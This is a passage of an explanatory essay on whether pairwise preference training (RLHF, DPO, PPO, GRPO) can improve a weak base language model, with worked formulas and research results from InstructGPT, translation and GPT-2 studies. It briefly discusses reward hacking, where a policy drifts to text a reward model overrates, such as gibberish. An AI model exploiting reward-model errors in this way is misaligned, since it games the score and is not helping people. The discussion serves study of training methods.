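# Whether a Weak Base Language Model Can Be Improved by Pairwise Human Preference Training

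## How pairwise preference training works and what makes a base model weak

Pairwise preference training is a family of methods for changing what a language model writes. A judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the winner more likely and responses like the loser less likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers mostly apply preference training to models that already give usable answers. What it can do for a model that starts out weak is less clear, because the judge can only choose between the responses shown.

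Pairwise preference training starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text and has not yet been trained on instructions or preferences. When given an instruction, it continues the text. In an invented example, the prompt is "Write a two-line note thanking my neighbour for feeding the cat." A base model might continue with "Write a three-line note apologising to your landlord for the noise. Write an invitation to a birthday party. (5 marks each)." This continuation is plausible because the prompt could easily come from a worksheet, but it doesn't help someone who wanted a note. Fortune (2022) described the same pattern in GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, which could respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases like it.

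Pretraining fits the model to the statistics of text, but the user wants a task done. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch. It also describes the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. With the 32,000-token vocabulary the paper gives for LLaMA, there are about 10^45 possible responses of just ten tokens. All training after pretraining works by shifting probability among possible responses.

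### The usual pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and their training method became the standard one.

1. **Pretraining.** The model trains on a large corpus, mostly from the internet, to raise the probability of each next token. The result is the base model.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** People write example responses, or demonstrations, and the model trains to imitate them. For InstructGPT this took about 13,000 prompts.
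3. **Comparisons.** The SFT model generates several responses to each prompt and labellers rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses at a time, so that one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.
4. **Reward model.** A second network, which starts as a copy of an SFT model but outputs a single number in place of text, learns to predict which response the labellers preferred.
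5. **Policy training.** The SFT model generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts probability towards the responses that scored well.

In step 5, the reward model scores the responses in place of human labellers, so some tens of thousands of ranked prompts can guide a much larger amount of training. Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and fitting a new reward model to those comparisons.

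SFT demonstrations give the model a target for every token, while preference training uses comparisons between two whole responses. Half of the information in a comparison is negative, because it marks one response as something to do less of. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the difference as one between copying behaviour that people like and inferring the goal behind their liking it.

By step 3 the model is no longer a base model, because demonstrations have already taught it to answer instructions. The standard pipeline therefore provides little evidence about what comparisons could do by themselves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats this kind of fine-tuning as a prerequisite for RLHF, but *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a good enough pretrained model can skip it when trained with a related method.

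Current practice adds more stages. Lambert describes a sequence of SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Because human comparisons are expensive, many projects instead use another language model's judgments or a ready-made reward model in the preference stage.

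### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The common rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, rising to 88% for 2 points and 95% for 3. The gap is the logarithm of the odds in A's favour, so each extra point multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.7.

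To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the dataset, where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

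The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. For a weak model, this means that a comparison shows which response was better but not whether either was good. Two useless responses with scores of −8 and −9 produce the same 73% preference as two excellent ones with scores of 4 and 3.

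The formula also assumes that each response to a prompt has one underlying score and that choices between responses reflect these scores with some noise. Real judges disagree, and a single scale may not capture why. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) asks whether reward modelling needs Bradley-Terry at all, but most work on language models still assumes the Bradley-Terry model.

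### The RLHF objective and the DPO loss

Policy training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

In the first term, x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response sampled from the policy, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and samples. In the second term, π_ref is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which policy training began. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). A larger β penalizes this movement more, which keeps the policy closer to the reference but limits how much it can increase the reward.

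For example, if β = 0.1 and a response's probability has risen from 1% under the reference to 10% under the policy, the log ratio is ln 10, or about 2.3. The penalty therefore lowers the response's score by 0.23.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a stand-in for human preferences. It was trained on responses like the SFT model's, and its scores become unreliable on very different responses, so an unrestrained policy can drift into text that scores highly but reads badly. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Both reasons depend on the reference being worth staying near. Lambert notes that RLHF starts from a strong pretrained model, whereas classical reinforcement learning starts from a random policy, and that drifting is harmful because the start is strong. If the reference is a weak model, the same term keeps the policy close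 to weak behaviour.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective with less machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective has an exact best policy, which reweights the reference model's probabilities according to reward. They turned that relation around, so that the policy's own probabilities imply a reward, and put the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for one pair is

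−log σ( β log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

with every symbol as before. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the winner has become since training began, and the second does the same for the loser. At the start the policy and the reference are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Each update pushes up the log probability of the winner and pushes down that of the loser, with more force on pairs that the implied reward currently ranks the wrong way round. There is no separate reward model, and the model does not have to generate anything during training.

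### Where the responses come from

DPO needs only a file of pairs, so someone has to choose where the responses come from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as a person or a different model. In reinforcement learning, on-policy strictly means that the data for an update came from the latest version of the policy. Lambert notes that people who work on preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models, including the checkpoint just before the present stage.

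A related distinction concerns when the judging happens. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only a fixed set of comparisons collected before training, from online RLHF, which collects new ones during training. The two distinctions are easy to confuse, but offline training can start with on-policy data. For example, a developer can sample pairs from the SFT model, have them judged once, and run DPO on the result, though the data go stale as the model changes. PPO with a frozen reward model combines fresh responses at every update with scores based on human judgements that may be months old.

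Rafailov and colleagues faced the off-policy case when they wanted to reuse public datasets. DPO needs a reference model that resembles the model that wrote the response pairs, which may not be available for a public dataset. They therefore fine-tune on the winning responses first and use the result as the reference, which adds a round of imitation before preference training.

The source of the pairs matters a lot for a weak model, because on-policy pairs can only contain answers the model already produces. Off-policy pairs can include much better answers, but the model may assign those answers almost no probability.

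### What "weak" can mean

People call a base model weak for at least three reasons. It may have few parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). It may have trained on little data. Or it may rarely succeed at the task in question, whatever its size and training.

Large models can be weak in that last sense. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and a vast training corpus, with the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produced the correct name, George W. Bush, but instead of stopping there, as an answer would, it drifted into text about state governors, executive orders and the calendar. More generally, Ouyang and colleagues note that making a model larger does not by itself make it better at following instructions.

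Conversely, a small model trained on a great deal of text may write an acceptable thank-you note most of the time, so it isn't weak at that task. A large network early in pretraining is weak in the data sense, even though it already has all its parameters. Success also depends on the task and the prompt. The worksheet-writing model above might write a good note if the prompt began with two other notes and a heading for the third.

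How much preference training is likely to help depends on why the base model is weak. A model with too few parameters is limited in what it can represent, and preference training doesn't add parameters. A model trained on too little data has gaps in its knowledge, which pairwise judgements can fill only very slowly. The most promising case seems to be a model that can already do a task but often fails, because training only has to make success more likely.

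### What "improved" can mean

"Improved" also needs a definition. It usually means that people prefer the new model's outputs. Researchers measure this as a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which judges choose the new model's output over the old one's. This is the least surprising kind of gain because it is closest to what the training optimises. It is also the easiest to achieve without making the answers better, since judges are known to favour longer answers and certain formats.

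A different claim is that accuracy rises, meaning the model correctly answers more questions with known solutions. A response can become warmer and better organised while its central fact stays wrong. Ouyang and colleagues measured labeller preference and benchmark performance separately, and they call it an "alignment tax" when training towards what people want lowers performance on other tasks.

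The strongest claim is that training produces a new behaviour, one the base model practically never showed. This is hard to establish because a language model normally gives some probability to every possible string, so "never" has to mean "too rarely to see", which depends on how many samples were checked. If 100 samples from the base model contain no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. An increase from 3% to 90% would feel like a new ability to a user, even though training had only made an existing behaviour common.

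OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) takes roughly that view of its own method. It says the training "unlocks" capabilities already in GPT-3, and cites as evidence that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That little training makes new abilities unlikely but doesn't rule them out. Lambert's 2023 Interconnects essay *How RLHF actually works* similarly lists adding basic capabilities among the things RLHF does not do. In his later book, he still finds the idea of drawing out hidden potential useful, but expects it to hold only for light training after the base model. Developers now use far more compute on reinforcement learning than OpenAI did for InstructGPT, much of it on verifiable rewards rather than comparisons.

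### Why comparisons are attractive, and what they require

Pairwise judgements are appealing because telling a good answer from a bad one is often much easier than writing a good one. Someone who could not explain the tides clearly may still see which of two explanations is clearer. Rafailov and colleagues similarly say that researchers turned from demonstrations to preferences because relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert examples. This makes preference training tempting for anyone with a weak model and no experts, because the judge would not need to be able to do the task.

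The advantage has limits. Lambert's 2023 essay describes choosing between two coherent multi-paragraph answers as very hard and partly a matter of gut feeling, often done without checking the facts. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that pairs are scarcer and more expensive than simple approval or disapproval of single responses. A choice between two responses also carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration specifies every word.

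The more serious limit for a weak model is that judges can only compare the responses they are given. Suppose the worksheet-writing model produces a real thank-you note once in a thousand attempts. Then only about two pairs in a thousand contain a note, and in the rest the judge is ranking worksheets. Those judgements still have some value, since, as Lambert points out, a model can learn from well-labelled pairs in which every response is wrong. But the model learns from them only which worksheets people find less bad. Judges need to see more real notes, which can come from a person, a stronger model, or the same model under a prompt or sampling method that makes notes less rare.

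## Why rarely produced responses are hard to reinforce

If nobody supplies example thank-you notes, the worksheet-writing model has to learn from its own samples, so how common the notes can become depends on how often it wrote them before training. Some of this dependence comes from the training objective and would remain even if training worked perfectly. The rest arises because training has to find the notes by sampling and then turn scores into changes to the model.

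### The best possible outcome

For a single prompt x, exactly one policy maximises the KL-penalised objective of RLHF:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by an exponential factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from this formula. Estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, but Z(x) cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt.

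The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a compact version. Write f(y) for the product π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Then r(x, y) equals β log[ f(y) / π_ref(y | x) ]. Substituting this into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves the policy's average of −β log[ π(y | x) / f(y) ]. Since f(y) is Z(x) times π*(y | x), the whole objective becomes

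−β · KL( π ‖ π* ) + β log Z(x)

The second term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The formula becomes easier to use when restated as odds. Let p be the total probability that the reference model gives to some behaviour, such as writing a real note, and suppose every response with that behaviour earns Δ more reward than every response without it. Then

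odds after training = p / (1 − p) · exp( Δ / β )

With β = 0.1 and a reward advantage of 1, which under Bradley-Terry means judges prefer the behaviour 73% of the time, the multiplier is e^10, or about 22,000. A behaviour that starts at 1 in 10,000 ends at odds of about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%. One that starts at 1 in a million reaches only about 2%, and one that starts at p = 0 stays there whatever the reward.

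The 2% maximises the objective, so more training wouldn't change it. Raising a behaviour from 1 in 10,000 to 69% adds 0.69 to the average reward and 0.57 to the KL penalty, so the objective increases. The same rise from 1 in a million would add 0.89 to the penalty, which is more than the gain in reward, so the objective would decrease.

These results are very sensitive to Δ/β because that ratio is in an exponent. Halving β to 0.05, or doubling the reward advantage to 2, raises the probability of the one-in-a-million behaviour to 99.8%. The objective is therefore less of a barrier than the 2% suggests, if the developer is willing to loosen the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes how, as β falls towards 0, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those that the reference supports.

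With a low β, the multiplier boosts responses that the reward model overrates just as much as good ones. If the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million piece of gibberish by 2 points, the gibberish's probability also rises to 99.8%. A loose penalty can help a rare good behaviour only if the reward model is accurate on rare responses, which are the ones it has been trained on least.

Developers can also train in rounds, each time making the latest policy the new reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same ideal end point as one round with the penalty strength β divided by k. In the example above, a second round would take the behaviour from 2% to 99.8%. But in the paper's experiments, which trained against a reward model, resetting the reference led to significantly higher true reward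 than lowering β. The formula for the end point can't explain this difference.

Sampling rules that discard all but the most likely next tokens can make p exactly 0, but the model itself does not. A probability of 1 in 10^45 is still effectively zero, for reasons that have little to do with the objective.

### How long the first example takes to appear

All the numbers above assume that training reaches the optimum. To get there from on-policy data, it first has to come across the behaviour.

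A comparison uses two samples, so if each sample has probability p of showing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)², or about 2p when p is small. On average, a 1-in-10,000 behaviour first appears after about 5,000 comparisons and a one-in-a-million behaviour after about 500,000. However, it can take much longer. For the 1-in-10,000 behaviour, there is a 37% chance that 5,000 comparisons contain no example and a 5% chance that 15,000 contain none.

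The table sets this cost beside the ideal outcome at β = 0.1, for three sizes of reward advantage.

| Starting probability | Ideal outcome, advantage 0.5 | Ideal outcome, advantage 1 | Ideal outcome, advantage 2 | Average pairs to first appearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.9% | 5,000 |
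| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% | 500,000 |

A developer can improve the values in the middle columns by changing one setting, but the last column depends only on the starting model and how people sample from it. Showing labellers more responses at once helps a bit. With nine responses per prompt, the most that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, a 1-in-10,000 behaviour would appear about once in 1,100 prompts.

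A single appearance is also weak evidence. With a reward advantage of 1, the judge still picks the other response 27% of the time, so the behaviour may well lose in the only pair that contains it. Ten appearances would show the judge's preference reasonably clearly, but if the behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses, collecting ten takes about 50,000 comparisons.

A reward model relaxes the limit on policy training, because it can cheaply score a million samples, which would include about 100 examples of a 1-in-10,000 behaviour. The catch is that the reward model learned from the human comparisons. If these contained the behaviour once or never, its score for the behaviour is a guess based on other kinds of text. (Theorists study this dependence on the starting model under the name of coverage, the probability it already gives to near-optimal responses.)

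### What a comparison of two bad answers teaches

Until the model produces the desired behaviour, judges can only compare bad answers with each other. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. So if every sampled response to a prompt is a worksheet, even a thousand judgements can only rank the worksheets. They don't determine whether a real note would score above the best worksheet, or by how much. The reward model will still score a note, but it does so by generalising from the responses it was trained on.

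Judgements between worksheets indirectly affect the notes. When training lowers the probability of a response, other responses gain the probability it loses. If each response had its own separate parameter, the others would gain in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose that one kind of worksheet makes up half the model's output and training eliminates it. A note that had a probability of 0.1% would then have 0.2%, even though no one had seen a note, but most of the freed probability would go to other worksheets.

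Negative feedback of this kind can be useful when good responses are not too rare. *CoRPO* (2025) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which penalising incorrect attempts, without rewarding correct ones, improved pass@k across the whole range of k. (Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.) Rewarding only correct attempts reduced the variety of the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues judged answers by correctness, not human preference.

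Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested comparisons between wrong answers. They sampled ten answers per question from language models and used answer keys to remove the correct ones. Language models then judged which of two wrong answers was less wrong. In a puzzle where the shortest path has length 5, for example, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. The judges agreed with an objective measure of wrongness only 70.9% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers still ran DPO on Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using 4,000 of these pairs per experiment. Averaged across four datasets, up to 7.0% of answers became correct, and the answers that stayed wrong were up to 9.0% less wrong.

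So a model can learn to give right answers from pairs that contain none. But the right answers in this experiment probably weren't rare, let alone as rare as a behaviour that shows up once in a million samples. Although the researchers removed right answers from the training pairs, the model could still produce them. Two of the four datasets were also multiple-choice, where steering away from bad options leaves few others. Some methods try to extrapolate from pairs of weak answers to answers better than either, but they don't usually draw both answers in a pair from the weak model itself.

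### Why similar rewards produce small updates

PPO and its relatives are policy gradient methods. They estimate which change to the model's parameters would raise the average reward fastest, and take a small step that way. For one prompt, the direction is the average over sampled responses of

( r(x, y) − V(x) ) · ∇ log π(y | x)

V(x) is the policy's average reward on the prompt, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that makes response y more likely. The update makes a response more likely if it scores above average and less likely if it scores below. If all the samples earn nearly the same reward, whether high or low, every bracketed term is close to zero and the model hardly changes.

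Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this into a bound. For rewards between −1 and 1, the length of the expected gradient on a prompt is at most

6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3)

where L is the length of the response in tokens, γ measures how strongly the network's outputs react to small changes in its parameters, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own responses. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound. PPO has the same weakness.

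When a behaviour is rare, the policy gradient that reinforces it is small. Suppose the behaviour has its own adjustable score inside the model, and the reward is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. If the model produces the behaviour with probability p, the policy gradient on that score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, and about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller, when p is 1 in 10,000. In imitation training, the gradient from a demonstration of the behaviour is 1 − p, which is close to its maximum when the behaviour is rare. The policy gradient has the extra factor p because the model has to produce the behaviour before it can learn from it.

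GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a policy gradient method that developers often use with verifiable rewards. It samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) point out in *Rewarding the Unlikely* that a group in which every answer fails contributes nothing to the update apart from the KL term. With 32 samples per problem and a success rate of 1 in 10,000, every answer would fail in about 997 groups out of 1,000.

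Razin and colleagues looked for this problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. The rewards came from task metrics or learned scoring models, not from human feedback. In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. The researchers read through outputs and found that the pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task. PPO changed the reward on these prompts much less than on others, whereas supervised fine-tuning improved rewards more evenly across prompts.

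In NarrativeQA, one of the affected datasets, the model answers questions about a passage. PPO alone reached a test reward of 0.12, and raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature or adding a bonus for randomness did not clearly improve on that. Higher learning rates don't help because they also enlarge the updates from every other prompt, and those updates still dominate. With supervised fine-tuning first, PPO reached 0.54.

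Reinforcement learning struggles with rare responses even when it doesn't have to find them by sampling, as PPO does. The researchers tested this on tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. They pretrained three small classifiers to spread their probability over several labels per example, then rewarded only one label, which for some examples was a label that pretraining had not included. On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised training got there quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/STD², compared with log(1/STD) for supervised training. When success is rare and earns a fixed bonus, STD² is roughly proportional to p. A behaviour that is 100 times rarer then takes about 100 times longer to learn through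 reinforcement, but only a fixed amount longer through supervised training.

A more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily speed up training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy usually produces. Small gaps between scores slow learning even when their order, which is all that accuracy measures, is correct. Even with a reward model designed to help, their upper bound on training time is inversely proportional to the policy's initial probability of producing a good enough response.

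Their experiments used Pythia-2.8B, an open model, after supervised fine-tuning. To avoid the cost of human judges, the researchers treated an existing reward model as the true preference and trained others to imitate it. They also made a version that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together. It improved the policy's true reward more slowly than reward models that ordered only about 60 to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Across the reward models they tried, the spread of scores on the starting policy's responses had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts. The average of spread and accuracy predicted the gain better, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy still matters because an inaccurate reward model will steer the policy toward worse responses if training continues for long enough.

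The same paper shows that the best reward model depends on the policy it is training. A ready-made reward model that separates good essays from very good ones may give about the same low score to every worksheet a weak model produces, leaving the policy with no useful differences in reward to learn from.

DPO largely avoids this shrinkage once the rare response is the winner in a pair, because its update isn't multiplied by the winner's probability. In the simplified case, the first update is as strong for a winner with a probability of 1 in a million as for one with a probability of 50%. When DPO trains on self-generated pairs, the difficulty is therefore mostly in getting a pair that contains the rare response.

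### An early test in machine translation

Machine translation researchers ran into these problems before InstructGPT existed. Their field had adopted reinforcement learning because it let them train directly on BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human reference. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) examines what this training actually does.

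They first simulated a single token choice. The model had a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, with one adjustable score for each, and its starting probabilities came from a real translation system. The target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most probable at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. Training used REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, which samples a token and raises its log probability in proportion to its reward. The researchers made the task easier in some ways by using a reward with no noise and a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times higher than usual in translation. They used that rate because no lower one produced any improvement.

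Within 100,000 steps, the target became the most probable token only if it had started as the second most probable. If it had started below fourth, its probability had barely risen even after a million steps, about as much training as a real translation system would get.

No reward was negative, so sampling a token either raised its probability or left it unchanged. Because the mediocre tokens started out likely, they were sampled and given their reward of 1 many times before the target received its first reward of 2. This concentrated the distribution further and made the target even less likely to be sampled. The researchers call this the peakiness effect. It matters in practice because, in a real translation system, when the right token was not already the top choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

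They then trained a full system on German-to-English translation, with rewards computed from BLEU, and the test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. As a control, they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1 for every output, and the score rose to 30.72. Nearly all the improvement might therefore have come from the output distribution becoming more concentrated rather than from the feedback.

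That result, which would be alarming for any kind of preference training, didn't hold up in general. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that the original experiments had left out some standard techniques, such as an average baseline, which subtracts a running average from each reward so that training makes below-average translations less likely. They also questioned the choice of task, because a system that has already trained on a dataset has little left to learn from feedback on the same data.

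So they took a system trained on one collection of texts and used reinforcement learning to adapt it to another. The rewards again came from BLEU, standing in for human feedback. These are the test scores:

| Training after the switch | Test BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 27.08 |
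| Supervised fine-tuning on reference translations | 29.38 |

The constant reward made the distribution more peaked than any of the informative rewards did, but it made scores worse at the learning rate used for the other runs and raised them by an average of only 0.09 at a tenth of that rate. This is good evidence that the gains in the other runs came from the feedback. Gains were much smaller, about half a point, on data like the system's original training data, which may be why a constant reward could look competitive in the earlier experiments. The researchers also found that correct tokens could rise from low ranks, particularly at higher sampling temperatures.

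I think Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply settled whether rewards matter, but it does not solve the problem of a weak start. A system that scores 20 BLEU on new material can already translate. They write that all their reinforcement methods would fail from scratch, because a random policy would never sample a translation with a reward above zero. Even in their best case, the system learned more from reference translations than from scores.

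The bias towards responses that are already likely also appears in much newer systems. He and colleagues trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on 9,600 mathematical statements, using the proof assistant Lean to check each proof automatically. They ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability before training. Training usually made the most likely proofs more likely, but it almost never did so for the rarest. As a result, the trained model did better than the original when each was allowed up to 16 attempts, and worse when both were allowed hundreds. The loss itself does not favour likely proofs, and the researchers suspect that the optimiser causes the bias. An extra reward for unlikely correct proofs reversed the pattern.

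### What changes when responses share parameters

Much of the arithmetic above, like the translation simulation, treats each response as if it had its own parameter. In a language model, the same parameters help produce every response to every prompt, so making one response more likely changes the probabilities of many others, including responses that nobody has sampled. Choshen and colleagues acknowledge this difference when they move from their simulation to a real translation system, where an update in one context can alter the predictions in another.

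Training on other prompts can make a rare behaviour much more common. The worksheet-writing model may write a thank-you note once in a million attempts when the prompt mentions a cat, but once in fifty when it mentions a wedding present. If judges reward the wedding notes, the model may learn something general about responding to requests, which would make cat notes more common before anyone has seen one. The figure of 500,000 comparisons applies only if training on other prompts leaves this one unaffected. Reward models generalise in a similar way, so one may score the first cat note sensibly because it was trained on other notes.

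He et al. found some evidence for this kind of transfer. They gave the model only one pass through the theorems, so it made its 32 attempts at each theorem before training on it. The original model proved 7,707 of the 9,600 theorems without further training. The model proved 7,860 with ordinary GRPO, and 8,065 with the reward for unlikely proofs and a second optimisation step per batch. The extra proofs must be partly due to training on other theorems. However, the gains are modest, and the researchers had picked most of the theorems because an earlier search had already found proofs for them.

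Transfer can also do harm. An update that favours one good worksheet may make worksheets in general more likely, and notes rarer. We can't tell from the formula for the optimal policy whether transfer will help or harm, because the formula describes only the optimum, not how a particular network changes during training.

The other complication is that a response can be rare even when each of its tokens is likely. If a model produces each correct token of a 100-token answer with probability 90%, the chance of getting all 100 right is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, even though every correct token is the model's most likely one. If training raises each probability to 99%, the chance of producing the complete answer rises to 37%. No token has to move up from a low rank, so the obstacle in the translation simulation does not arise.

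Comparisons work well in this case. A check that accepts only perfect answers would reject nearly everything the model wrote. But the average answer contains ten errors, while some have six and others fourteen, and a judge comparing those two kinds can prefer the one with six. These preferences give the model useful information from the first pair, long before it writes a perfect answer.

Suppose instead that the answer depends on one unlikely step. The worksheet-writing model might be able to finish a note that starts with "Dear", but almost always starts with "Write". Its notes could be just as rare as the 100-token answer, at 1 in 38,000. But two typical samples both start with "Write", so choosing the better one does not teach the model to start with "Dear". Someone could fix that by typing "Dear" at the start of the model's answer.

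## What preference training has done for small models and how the gain changes with size

Researchers began training language models on human comparisons in 2019, when a model with fewer than a billion parameters still counted as large. The early experiments therefore show what comparisons can do for models that are small by today's standards. Later studies compared several sizes, and their results seem to conflict on whether small or large models gain more.

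### Changing the style of GPT-2

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with a version of GPT-2 that had 774 million parameters. Paid labellers read the opening of a text and four continuations by the model, then picked the best one. Offering four options in place of two spread the effort of reading the opening over more candidates. The reward model used an extension of Bradley-Terry to four options:

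P(labeller picks option b) = e^r(b) / ( e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4) )

With two options, this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. If one continuation scores 1 point above three equal rivals, the labeller picks it 48% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

In the two style tasks, GPT-2 read a short excerpt from a collection of books and added 24 tokens. Labellers looked for "positive and happy" continuations in one task and "vividly descriptive" ones in the other. The researchers had already trained the model on plain text from the same books, so it could continue a story, but they gave it no examples of the target styles.

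Labellers preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original model's for 88% of openings in the sentiment task and 86% in the descriptiveness task. For an opening in which three visitors walk up to the counter of a police station, the original model had them introduce themselves, while one of the trained model's continuations had the constable wave them in with twinkling eyes.

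Training on more than 5,000 human choices hardly helped. A model trained on 20,000 choices beat one trained on 5,000 on only 52% of openings for sentiment and 53% for descriptiveness, and performance fell only with fewer than 5,000. The labels weren't very consistent. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, and with the hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment choices.

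The researchers suggest that the style tasks needed little data because pretrained models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. The reward model was built on GPT-2, so it mostly needed the comparisons to identify a distinction it had already learned in pretraining.

The KL divergence from the starting model also limits how rare the rewarded behaviour could have been. If the starting model shows a behaviour with probability p, a policy that always shows it has a divergence of at least ln(1/p). Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near 6 for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. Training could therefore make a behaviour universal only if the starting model already showed it in at least about one in 400 continuations for descriptiveness, or one in 22,000 for sentiment. Cheerful sentences in stories are surely much more common than either,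 so these tasks did not test a rare behaviour.

An even smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, learned from labels produced by a classifier instead of a person. The classifier had been trained on Amazon reviews and always chose the more positive of the continuations it was shown. After training on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the model scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. So a very small model can learn from this kind of feedback, at least when the labels are perfectly consistent.

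### Learning to copy

Ziegler and colleagues used the same method for summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, with up to 60,000 human choices. They put "TL;DR:" after each text, as Reddit users do before a summary, and let GPT-2 continue, rather than first training it on demonstrations.

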